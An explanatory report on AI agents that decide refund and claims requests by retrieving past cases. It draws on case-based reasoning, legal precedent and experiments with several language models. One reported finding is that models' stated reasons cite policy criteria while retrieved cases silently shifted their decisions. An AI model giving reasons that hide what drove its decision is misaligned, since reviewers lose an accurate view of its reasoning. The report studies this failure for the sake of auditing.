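# Irrelevant Precedents in Retrieval-Augmented Agents: How Poor Retrieval Produces Wrong Decisions That Look Justified

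## How an agent decides by looking up past cases

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that makes decisions or takes actions rather than only answering questions. Many agents work from a store of past cases. When a new request arrives, a search component called the retriever finds the most similar cases, and the language model is given those cases when it decides the request. The method suits refund desks, warranty services and claims teams because they already have a policy, a stream of requests and a record of past decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the stored cases precedents and divide each into its facts and its label, which is the recorded decision. The word "precedent" comes from law. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) adopts an old legal definition of a precedent as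 an earlier case that may serve as an example or rule for later ones.

### Case-based reasoning

The method is older than language models. Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s. Its first system was arguably CYRUS, a program that Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described the method as a cycle of four steps, and researchers still use their description:

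1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
3. Revise the proposal, by testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever may help with future problems, usually by storing the new case.

One of their illustrations is a physician who remembers a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They mention in passing that the two patients must be alike in important symptoms, not in something like hair colour. In *CBR in Context*, Leake (1996) made this condition a separate step, in which the reasoner works out which features of the new situation are relevant before searching. Leake also stated the method's two assumptions, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the problems an agent meets tend to recur.

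In simple classification tasks, Aamodt and Plaza explain, a system reuses a past case by treating its differences from the new case as irrelevant and copying its outcome. They call this a trivial type of reuse. Approving or denying a claim is a simple classification task of this kind. More careful systems adapt the old solution to the differences, but adaptation was so hard to program that, according to Leake, many systems had dropped it by 1996. These simpler systems retrieved a case, proposed its solution and left a human user to judge whether it fit.

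Language models have revived the approach. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, define a case as a record of a problem, a solution, an outcome and some metadata, and they have the language model adapt past cases to new problems. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), agents mostly use past cases as examples in the model's context rather than drawing general lessons from them. The model therefore receives the irrelevant details of each case along with the relevant ones.

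*Memento* (2025) describes a design for agents that learn from past tasks without retraining the language model. Its formula for how such an agent decides multiplies two probabilities: μ(c | s, M), the chance that the retriever picks case c from the store M in situation s, and p(a | s, c), the chance that the model takes action a given the situation and the case. The formula has no separate term for whether c applies to s, so either the retriever has to pass over a case that doesn't fit or the model has to detect the mismatch while reusing it.

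### Why designers want precedents

Written rules leave room for interpretation, and a model may not interpret them the same way twice. When Yao and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a paraphrased refund policy and a guest's complaint about hot water, it approved the refund in three of six runs. Relying on past decisions should be more consistent, because every decision-maker starts from the same record.

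Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared precedents with written guidelines on five tasks. Three were decisions to keep or remove comments in Reddit communities, and two were toxicity ratings that had to match the views of particular demographic groups. Language models that used past decisions came closer to the groups' own judgments in four tasks, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points, and the difference in the fifth was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that past decisions can convey norms that a group has never managed to write down. However, the gains cannot be attributed to similarity search alone, because after retrieval the model sorted each case into "precedent" or "doesn't apply", and the final decision followed from the cases labelled "precedent".

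Precedents also help explain decisions. Chen and Zhang point out that a list of the exact cases behind a judgment makes the reasoning easier to audit. Leake expected users to trust a case-based system more readily than a neural network because the system can show them an actual prior case as support. But it can just as easily show them a real case that does not apply.

The rules also leave some requests unsettled. Caputo argues that a model given the principle of fairness has only its rough general sense of the word to guide it, whereas a set of decided cases gives it detailed examples. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting such cases to complement high-level rules. They held six workshops with 20 legal experts to identify each case's "key dimensions", the features that affect which answer is appropriate. For a mobile game company that sells user data,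 one of these was whether any of the players were minors. Identifying these features took people with legal training, and an ordinary retriever has no such list.

### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical seller pays for accidental damage only if the customer bought accident cover. A customer without that cover claims for a cracked phone screen. The seller's claims agent finds the three most similar past claims. If all three had the same outcome, the agent follows it and cites those claims in its explanation. Otherwise, it passes the claim to a person.

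| Claim | Facts on the sheet | Accident cover | Recorded decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claim | Dropped on pavement, screen cracked, touch works, 8 months old | No | None yet |
| Past claim 1 | Dropped on pavement, screen cracked, touch works, 7 months old | Yes | APPROVE |
| Past claim 2 | Dropped on stairs, screen cracked, touch works, 9 months old | Yes | APPROVE |
| Past claim 3 | Fell from a table, screen cracked, touch works, 8 months old | Yes | APPROVE |

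The agent first turns the claim into a query, the text that the retriever compares with the store. In the simplest setup, the query is the fact sheet itself. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also describes agent-based systems that decide when to search and which collection to search.

Next the retriever scores the stored cases. One family of methods counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The usual weight is the inverse document frequency, log₁₀(N/df), where N is the number of documents in the store and df is the number that contain the word. Suppose the seller has 10,000 past claims. If "pavement" occurs in 100 of them and "cracked" in 1,000, their weights are 2 and 1. The word "no" might occur in 8,000, for a weight of about 0.1, and "cover", a field name printed on every claim sheet, has a weight of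 zero. A match on "pavement", where the phone fell, then counts about twenty times as much as a match on "no", the word that decides the claim. The classic score, tf-idf, multiplies this weight by a measure of how often the word occurs in the document. BM25, a common variant, also limits how much repetition can raise the score and corrects for document length.

Word counting fails when the customer writes "shattered display" and the record has "cracked screen". Embeddings address this by representing each text as a list of numbers, or vector, which a language model computes so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever computes the vectors of all stored cases in advance. When a query q arrives, it computes the query's vector and scores each case d by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, q·d / (|q||d|), which is 1 when they point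 the same way. A nearest-neighbour search, usually approximate for speed, finds the highest scores. Jurafsky and Martin note that because the system encodes query and case separately, the score cannot fully account for how the words in one relate to the words in the other.

A single cosine similarity score also has to reflect both what a text is about and how its parts fit together. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that no fixed cut-off on this score can reliably separate paraphrases from slightly edited near-misses, such as a sentence with a negation moved or reversed. When the researchers added structured counterexamples to the training of a small retrieval model to address this, its ranking score on general search tasks fell from 0.439 to 0.401.

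In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how retrievers respond to reversed claims. They had a language model rewrite documents to reverse one claim in each and leave the rest unchanged, then compared a retriever's scores for the two versions. Two current embedding models scored the original higher in 56 and 52 per cent of pairs, close to chance. BM25 did so in 69 per cent, and in 84 per cent where the edit changed less than a fiftieth of the text. This doesn't necessarily mean that BM25 handles negation better, because removing one of the query's words lowers a word-overlap score whatever the new wording means. The edits were also imperfect. In a sample of 120 pairs, one of two human checkers judged that only 58 per cent of the rewritten documents no longer supported the original claim. Still, the embedding scores for the two versions typically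 differed by only about 0.01, which is very little to rank them by. Two claim sheets that differ only in "accident cover: yes" and "accident cover: no" are a similar pair.

A designer can avoid some of this by comparing cases field by field. Hatalis and colleagues define similarity as a weighted sum, Σ wⱼ·simⱼ, over the features j of a case. With ten fields of equal weight, a past claim that matches the new one on everything except accident cover scores 0.9. If the designer gives half the total weight to accident cover, the same claim scores 0.5. This adjustment isn't possible with an embedding of the whole sheet, which has no separate weight for each field, and it requires someone to know beforehand which field deserves more weight.

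The retriever then sorts the cases and passes on the top k, here three, even if the best matches are poor. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results by estimated relevance, and some set a minimum score. A minimum would not stop the cracked-screen claims, because their scores are high. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, BM25 searched a store that held twelve near-copies of each request, half with facts that called for approval and half with facts that called for denial. For 61 of 65 requests, all three results were near-copies of the request itself. These are excellent results by the retriever's standard, but they don't settle whether the agent should approve or deny the request.

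Finally, the cases enter the model's context, the text it reads when it answers. In the set-up of Yao and colleagues, this text contains the policy's numbered criteria, the request's fact sheet and the past cases, each followed by its decision. The model can therefore check the cases against the written criteria as well. It returns APPROVE or DENY and a one-sentence reason. The invented seller's agent has only its procedure and the three claims. It approves the claim on the grounds that the company paid for screens cracked in a fall in past claims 1, 2 and 3.

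The three claims the agent cited exist and are correctly labeled, and the agent reported them accurately and followed its procedure exactly. The company still paid a claim it did not owe. The decision lacks warrant, the relation by which a source supports a conclusion for the facts at hand. It is only apparently warranted, because it cites real sources and follows from them, but those sources do not apply to this case.

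### Four faults behind a wrong payment

The same payment could have come about in other ways, and the remedy depends on the fault behind it.

The store may contain no useful case. If the seller has only handled battery claims, a top-three search for any other kind of claim still returns three battery cases. Anyone who opens the citations will see that they concern batteries. The agent should have abstained, that is, declined to decide or passed the claim to a person.

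In the cracked-screen example, the retriever found near-miss cases, which closely resemble the new claim but differ in a feature that changes the right decision. Correcting the records would not help, because they contain no errors. Adding more approved claims from customers with accident cover would only give the agent more inapplicable cases to cite.

An applicable case can also have the wrong label. Suppose another customer without accident cover once claimed for a cracked screen, and a clerk entered APPROVE by mistake. That case matches the new one on the feature that matters, and an agent that follows it will repeat the clerk's mistake. The retain step can create such records without a clerk, because the agent may store its own mistaken approval. The next customer without cover then has a precedent that fits exactly but has the wrong outcome. Aamodt and Plaza advised marking a stored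 case as unevaluated until its result is known, which in medicine can take months.

The model may also misread a relevant case. For example, the retriever may return a claim that the seller denied for lack of cover, and the model may report it as an approval. A groundedness test, which measures how far the retrieved text supports the output, can catch this error because the text contradicts the reason given. But the cracked-screen decision would pass the same test because the three past claims support what the agent wrote about them.

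Attackers can also plant false records in a store to steer an agent's decisions, which is a security problem with its own defences. The rest of this report covers retrieved cases that are genuine and accurately recorded but don't apply to the decision at hand. It discusses wrong labels and misreadings only where an experiment has to distinguish them from inapplicable cases.

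## Theory: why a similar case need not be an applicable one

### Warrant

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave "warrant" its technical sense in 1958. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers as evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda. A listener can accept the evidence and still ask, "How do you get there?" *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) explains that the answer is the warrant, which justifies inferring the claim from the evidence. The warrant has to be a general statement, in this case that people born in Bermuda are normally British subjects, because the listener could ask the same question about any further facts about Harry.

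In the cracked-screen example, the evidence is that the company paid three earlier claims. It paid them because those customers had bought accident cover, so those claims are not a reason to pay a customer who hadn't.

In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use the idea to define errors by AI systems that answer legal questions. Their framework, Claim-Law Authority Warrant (CLAW), treats warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a context k. An authority is a source such as a statute or a court decision. The context includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The relation holds if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the legal status the system attributes to it.

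In their main example, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The system answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who reads the wrong answer on day 35 might abandon an appeal that is still open.

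This answer would pass checks that the source exists and is on topic. It could also pass a groundedness test, because the cited rule contains the 30-day deadline. If the user had lost to a private company, the same answer and citation would have been right. Only k differs between the two versions, so a test that uses only the claim and the source cannot distinguish them.

Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their labels in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts and three answers to each by hand: one that applied a default rule and relied on a real source, one that refused to help, and one that gave only what the sources supported. From these 18 answers they extracted 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All 18 answers passed the checks for existence and topic, but only 7 responded to the user appropriately. Five of the six default answers lacked warrant. The exception was the 30-day answer to a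 user who really had lost to a private company. All six refusals failed the check for an appropriate response because they withheld information that the sources supported.

The researchers wrote the answers themselves and designed the prompts so that a wrong answer could easily cite a real, relevant source, so these figures do not measure any AI system. The pilot shows that an answer can pass the usual citation checks and still lack warrant, and that an annotator can record the difference. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 prompts, answers from several public systems and two annotators. They accept that their argument would weaken if the warrant labels rarely changed the result.

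### The similarity assumption

To bridge the gap, case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Philosophers have long argued over whether this assumption is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces one version of it to John Stuart Mill, who held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. In the earlier ten-field comparison, a past claim that differed from the new one only in accident cover also scored 0.9, yet the new claim has no chance of deserving the same outcome.

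The encyclopedia raises two objections to this kind of counting. First, nobody can say how many properties a thing has, so the proportion depends on how they are listed. A claim sheet that split the place of the fall into street, surface and weather would make two pavement accidents look more alike without any change in the facts. Second, the listed properties are not a random sample, because whoever presents the analogy selects them. The problem underlying both objections is relevance, since some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion and should add no support, however many there are.

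In the 1980s, Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed a stricter bridge called a determination rule. It has the form Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ), which means that the values of P₁ to Pₘ fix the value of Q. The encyclopedia adapts one of their examples, in which a used car's value to a particular buyer depends on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars agree on all six, they have the same value, so anyone who knows the value of one can validly deduce the value of the other. Any other differences between the cars are irrelevant.

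A determination rule defines applicability exactly. A past case applies if it agrees with the new one on every variable that decides the outcome. Precedents are still useful under such a rule, because it identifies the variables without specifying F. A company may know that cover, cause of damage and age decide a claim without having written down how they combine, and its past decisions can fill that gap.

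According to the encyclopedia, establishing a determination rule is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. Medical researchers, for example, test drugs on animals without knowing every attribute that might affect the result. An agent's designer is sometimes in a better position, because a company that wrote its own refund policy can often list the variables that decide a refund. For discretionary decisions, such as whether a late cancellation deserves sympathy, there may be no such list.

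### When copying a neighbour is safe

Exact agreement on every deciding variable is a demanding condition, and most systems that copy a neighbour's outcome rely on a weaker one, that merit changes gradually. Let m(x) be the merit of case x, a number above zero if the right decision is approval and below zero if it is denial. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the new case x and a past case x′. Suppose that for every pair of cases

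|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

where K is a fixed number that limits how fast merit can change with distance. If the company rightly approved x′, then m(x′) is positive, and the merit of the new case is at least m(x′) − K·d(x, x′). That is still positive as long as m(x′) is larger than K·d(x, x′). The argument for denials is the same with the signs reversed. The outcome therefore carries over whenever

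|m(x′)| > K · d(x, x′)

Suppose the seller's accident cover lasts 24 months and, among customers who bought it, only the phone's age matters. Merit is then 24 minus the age in months, distance is the difference in age, and K is 1. An approved claim for an 8-month-old phone has a merit of 16, so its outcome is safe to copy for any phone less than 16 months older or younger. An approved claim for a 23-month-old phone has a merit of only 1. A new claim for a 25-month-old phone is two months away and should be rejected.

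So a close match isn't enough. The past case must also have been clear enough that its difference from the new one wouldn't change the decision. The usual store doesn't record how clear each case was. Both phones would have the label APPROVE, even though one claim was easy and the other nearly failed.

The condition fails if the retriever's distance omits a deciding feature. Suppose two claims are identical except that one customer has accident cover and the other does not, and their merits are 1 and −1. If the distance ignores cover, d is 0 while the merits differ by 2, so the condition requires 2 ≤ K·0, which no finite K can satisfy. A larger store doesn't help, because it only supplies neighbours that are closer by a distance that still ignores cover.

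More often, the retriever gives the deciding feature some weight but too little. In the earlier sheet with ten equally weighted fields, let distance be the total weight of the fields that differ. Two claims that differ only in cover are 0.1 apart, so K must be at least 20. The guarantee then holds only at distances below 0.05. A single mismatch adds 0.1, so the guarantee covers only exact matches. If the designer gives cover half the total weight and divides the rest equally, K can fall to 4 and the guarantee extends to distances below 0.25. A past claim can then differ in any four of the other nine fields and its outcome will still apply.

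Embeddings can make the gap much smaller. When Abrishamchian and colleagues reversed a claim in a document, the retriever's score typically moved by about 0.01. If missing cover put two claim sheets only that far apart, K would be at least 200, and copying would be safe only within 0.005. Many harmless differences in wording would be larger than that, so a cut-off tight enough to exclude the wrong cases may exclude most of the right ones too.

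The inequality is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. Many past cases outside the safe distance will happen to have the right outcome, so an agent that copies them will often be correct, but the similarity score does not guarantee that.

### What further cases add

Retrieving three cases instead of one and following the majority can make decisions more or less accurate, depending on the quality of retrieval. Suppose each retrieved case has a probability p of having the right outcome for the new request, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of three are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time if p is 0.8, which is better than a single case, but only 35.2 per cent of the time if p is 0.4, which is worse. Retrieving five cases widens the gap, to 94.2 per cent and 31.7 per cent.

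The seller's agent is stricter and decides only when all three cases agree. If the cases are independent, unanimous cases are right 98.5 per cent of the time when p is 0.8, but only 22.9 per cent of the time when p is 0.4. The decision looks equally well supported in both situations because the precedents agree, although it is usually wrong when p is 0.4.

Assuming that the cases are independent is also optimistic. The retriever chooses all three with the same query and the same score, so if the score gives too little weight to accident cover, it does so for all of them. At worst, the three are right or wrong together. They then always agree, and with p at 0.8, a unanimous result is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than a single case.

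The mix of cases in the store also matters. Customers without accident cover may seldom claim for a cracked screen. Suppose they account for one in ten of the cracked-screen claims on record, and the retriever's score does not take cover into account. For a new customer without cover, p is then 0.1. In 72.9 per cent of such cases, all three retrieved claims will come from customers with cover, and the agent will approve the claim with no sign of doubt. Making the store a hundred times larger would not change these figures if the proportions stayed the same.

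### How lawyers test a precedent

Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, since no two cases are identical and judges still have to decide which earlier rulings bind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that theorists usually require two cases to be the same in all relevant respects, but that this leaves open which respects are relevant.

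Three British decisions show that a case can resemble a precedent on the surface without being governed by it. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. She had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. But a court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A text search based on the crane case would probably rank the lift case well above the ginger beer case, even though the opportunity to inspect distinguished the crane case from both.

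When a court declines to follow a precedent because of such a difference, lawyers say it distinguishes the earlier case. In the encyclopedia's example, a court has ruled that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back. In a later case, the recipient has also relied on the property, for instance by using it as security for a loan, and the court may let that recipient keep it. The later ruling must retain the conditions of the earlier one and add the new fact, and this narrower rule must still support the earlier result. These constraints stop a court from using any convenient difference to avoid a precedent.

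Researchers in AI and law have turned this practice into tests that a program can run. In *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon describe cases by their factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. In *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, Prakken works through an example from US trade secrets law, in which the plaintiff accuses the defendant of misusing a secret.

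| Factor | Favours | Precedent 1 (plaintiff won) | Precedent 2 (defendant won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | No | No |
| Defendant bribed an employee | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information available elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product open to reverse engineering | Defendant | No | No | Yes |
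| Plaintiff told outsiders the secret | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under what Horty calls the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. It must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and it must contain no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Prakken restates this as a search for relevant differences. Write pro(c) for the factors in case c that favour the outcome in question and con(c) for those against it. If precedent c has that outcome, its relevant differences from the new case f are

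D(c, f) = (pro(c) \ pro(f)) ∪ (con(f) \ con(c))

where the backslash means "without". Prakken proves that the precedent forces the outcome exactly when this set is empty.

In the table, the new case lacks the deception of precedent 1 and adds the possibility of reverse engineering, so the plaintiff's victory doesn't carry over. Unlike in precedent 2, there are security measures and the information isn't available elsewhere, so the defendant's victory doesn't carry over either, and the precedents leave the case open. A system that counted matching rows would decide for the defendant, because the new case matches precedent 2 in three rows and precedent 1 in only two. Prakken also proves that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, neither set of differences can contain the other, so neither precedent is closer in a purely logical sense.

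In the cracked-screen example, each of the three past claims had accident cover, a factor in favour of approval that the new claim lacks. D contains that factor, so none of the past claims forces an approval, however many other details they share with the new one.

Unlike a distance, this test also has a direction. Suppose the seller approved a claim for a phone 20 months into its 24 months of cover. A claim for a 2-month-old phone with the same cover is stronger, so it should succeed too, although the ages are 18 months apart. A claim for a 25-month-old phone should fail, although its age differs by only five months. The usual similarity score between two cases is the same in both directions, so it can't express that one case is stronger than the other. Prakken proposes a version of the test for quantities such as age that requires specifying only which side higher values favour.

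In Horty's second version, the reason model, the cases a precedent covers depend on which of the factors favouring the winner the court relied on. If the court in precedent 1 had decided on the deception alone, the precedent would also cover plaintiffs who took no security measures. Without a recorded reason, a reader has to assume that every favourable factor was necessary. The labels APPROVE and DENY include no reasons, so an agent that follows them cannot know which new cases a past decision covers.

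Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) considers a new case where one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires one for the defendant, and resolves such conflicts by the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts. A claims store holds similar information if it records when the policy changed and whether a clerk or a supervisor made the decision, but a similarity score based only on the facts of each claim would ignore it.

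An earlier program, CATO, taught law students to argue about such differences. According to Prakken, a side in CATO can cite any precedent that it won and that shares at least one favourable factor with the new case. This test is easy to pass, but the opponent can reply with a counterexample or by distinguishing the precedent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how the first side can then play down the difference by naming another factor that substitutes for the missing one or cancels the additional one. CATO allows this only if the two factors fall under a common heading in its hierarchy. For example, a lawyer might argue that bribing an employee can stand in for deceiving the plaintiff because both are improper ways to obtain a secret. The seller's agent stops after citing precedents, so no one distinguishes the three past claims from the new one.

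### Letting the new case defeat old ones

A family of methods builds that objection into the decision procedure. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2020), in *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, treat each case as an argument that can attack others. The procedure starts from a default outcome, such as not guilty. A past case attacks the default, or a less detailed past case, if their outcomes differ. The new case attacks every irrelevant past case, which in the simplest version means any past case with a feature that the new one lacks. The procedure accepts every argument that has no attacker, then every argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments. If the default is accepted, the new case gets the default outcome.

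The method works on the cracked-screen example when the default is denial. The past claims have the features "cracked screen" and "accident cover". The new claim has only "cracked screen", so it attacks all three past claims, the default stands and the company doesn't pay.

But suppose the sheet records the absence of a cover instead. The past claims now have the single feature "cracked screen", and the new claim has "cracked screen" and "no cover". The new claim contains everything in the past ones, so they count as relevant and the method approves the payment, even though the facts are the same in both versions. Legal researchers know this difficulty well. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, the absence of a factor in CATO is generally no reason to find for the other side, and where absence does matter, the designers add a separate factor for it.

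Paulino-Passos and Toni give an example with the same structure. The store contains one homicide case, in which the defendant was found guilty. When a new defendant has killed someone in self-defence, the method predicts guilty, ignoring the self-defence as it would any other additional feature. It predicts acquittal for the next person who acted in self-defence only after a court acquits this defendant and the case enters the store. The store cannot represent an exception until a case involving it has been decided correctly.

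They also prove that the method will predict the nearest past cases' outcome if those cases all share it and no two stored cases have identical features but opposite outcomes. The nearest cases are the most detailed past cases whose features all appear in the new one. This is a better filter than a similarity score because it excludes past claims that depended on something the new claim lacks. The theorem still guarantees only agreement with the nearest cases. In the self-defence example, the nearest case was the earlier homicide, and the theorem held even though the prediction was wrong.

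Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that when a system using the standard method stores one of its own decisions, the outcomes of other cases can change, even though the store already implied that decision. Their modified method avoids this and is equivalent to keeping only the "surprising" cases, roughly those whose outcomes the rest of the store would not have predicted.

A method can also fail to use the deciding feature when the store does contain it. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tool that classifies patients as in good or poor health. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health, and another had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises, eats well and has an infection. The standard method predicts good health, because the infection case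 doesn't include exercise and a good diet and so cannot count as an argument against the healthy case. Gould and colleagues let a clinician rank the infection above the other features, which reverses the prediction. Their method beat other interpretable models on data from a brain tumour trial, but it depends on a person who knows which features to rank first.

### Where the features come from

All these tests depend on the cases being described in the right terms. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge in a note that their model relies on the factors capturing every significant nuance. A factor for whether someone left a job may be enough in one dispute, but another dispute may depend on whether the person resigned. They add that judges rarely state factors explicitly, so analysts have to extract them from the decisions and from legal treatises.

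A missing feature sometimes produces a contradiction between cases. In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) discuss a case store with two homicides that have identical descriptions but opposite outcomes. This may be a clerical error, or the acquitted defendant may have been a minor and the store had no way to record age. A designer who finds such a contradiction can look for the missing feature. The seller's store might never contain one. If every customer who claimed had accident cover, all the cracked-screen claims would be approved and the records would look consistent.

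A program can try to learn which features matter. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, trained decision trees on past cases and used the trees' yes-or-no tests as the features for their argumentation method. On 2,000 simulated claims for a welfare benefit, the best version was 99.6 per cent accurate. On COMPAS, a set of 6,172 records of US defendants, it predicted who would reoffend with about 66 per cent accuracy, slightly below the decision trees themselves. This difference fits the theory, because fixed eligibility rules determined the welfare outcomes, while reoffending depends on many factors that court files don't record. High accuracy on the simulated claims doesn't prove that the method found the right features, and the researchers did not examine its reasons in depth.

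Theory can show when copying a past decision is safe, but not how often real agents go wrong. That depends partly on p, which varies with the incoming requests, the contents of the store and the retriever. The calculations also assume that the agent simply copies the retrieved outcomes. A language model that reads the written policy alongside the past cases might notice the missing cover and deny the claim, or it might follow three matching approvals. Only experiments can establish how often it does each.

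## Experiments that vary the past decisions shown to a model

To find out which of these a model does, Yao and colleagues gave language models the same request many times and changed only the past cases shown beside it. The requests were for refunds, repairs, penalty relief and insurance payments under nine real policies, including those of Airbnb, Steam, Best Buy and the US tax authority. The researchers paraphrased each policy into five or six numbered criteria and told the model to decide by applying them to the verified facts, so the past cases were extra material.

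The researchers started with 310 candidate requests and kept 65 close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in one, two or three of four trial decisions. For each one, they wrote near-copies with a few facts changed so that the policy called for approval ("approve-side" cases) or denial ("deny-side" cases). The model saw three cases from one side at a time, all labeled APPROVE, all labeled DENY, or all unlabeled. This let the researchers change the facts or the labels while holding the other fixed, which isn't possible in a real store, where the two always arrive together.

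### Ten minutes of hot water

In the Airbnb complaint mentioned earlier, a guest on a five-night stay found that the shower went cold after about ten minutes. The guest reported the problem with a video on the first day, and stayed. The policy covers an advertised amenity that does not work but excludes minor inconveniences.

The three deny-side cases are a shower head that sprays slightly to one side, guests who used up the hot water by leaving a tap on for an hour, and a guest who complains three weeks after checkout without evidence. The approve-side cases are a host who cancels the day before arrival, a lack of hot water in winter, and a lack of any running water.

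| Past cases shown | Labels | DeepSeek's approvals in six runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| Deny-side | DENY | 0 |
| Deny-side | APPROVE | 6 |
| Deny-side | None | 6 |
| Approve-side | None | 0 |

Changing three labels raised DeepSeek's approvals from zero to six out of six, which looks like copying. But DeepSeek also approved every time when the deny-side cases had no labels, and never when the approve-side cases had none. Without labels, the facts of the cases moved its decisions away from the outcome those facts supported.

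In the reasons Yao and colleagues print, DeepSeek cites the same criterion for both outcomes. In one run it describes the hot water as a non-functioning amenity, and in another as a minor inconvenience. Both readings of the policy are reasonable, so a reviewer who compared the reason with the policy would probably accept either. None of the printed excerpts mentions a past case, so the reviewer would see no sign that the past cases had changed the decision.

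### How far labels and facts move a decision

Let A(l, s) be the approval rate when the three cases have label l and come from side s, where a is the approve side and d the deny side. The label effect L is the change in approval when the labels go from DENY to APPROVE, averaged over the two sides:

L = ½ [A(APPROVE, a) − A(DENY, a) + A(APPROVE, d) − A(DENY, d)]

The facts contrast F compares the two sides without labels:

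F = A(none, a) − A(none, d)

An unlabelled case records no decision. The policy and the request stay the same. A model that only applied the criteria would have an F of zero.

DeepSeek approved 51.5 per cent of the requests without any past cases. With them, its approval rates were as follows.

| Facts of the three cases | With DENY labels | Without labels | With APPROVE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
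| Approve-side | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Deny-side | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

The labels changed approval by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, so L, their average, is 39.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 28.7 to 49.0. F is −23.8 points. Each effect had the same sign in all nine policies. The label effect was larger, 53.7 points, on 34 requests under invented policies, so DeepSeek's memory of the real policies cannot explain it.

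Many of the approve-side cases depended on a different criterion from the request, as the cancelled stay does. The researchers therefore wrote a second, "same-rule" set that changed only the facts relevant to the criterion that made the request a close call. They also tested three Claude and three GPT models of different sizes. In the table, brackets mark estimates whose 95 per cent interval includes zero.

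| Model | L, original cases | L, same-rule cases | F, original cases | F, same-rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | (−12.1) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | (−4.4) | (−3.6) | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | (+3.8) | (+2.3) | −12.8 | −25.1 |
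| GPT-6.1 Sol | (−3.1) | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the labels. The largest model of each family, Opus and Sol, did not, and Sol shifted slightly in the opposite direction with the same-rule cases. But unlabelled facts shifted the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models with both sets of cases, and the two models that followed the labels least had the largest facts contrasts on the same-rule set, so using a larger model isn't a general remedy. An average near zero can also result from shifts that cancel out. With the same-rule cases, APPROVE labels raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

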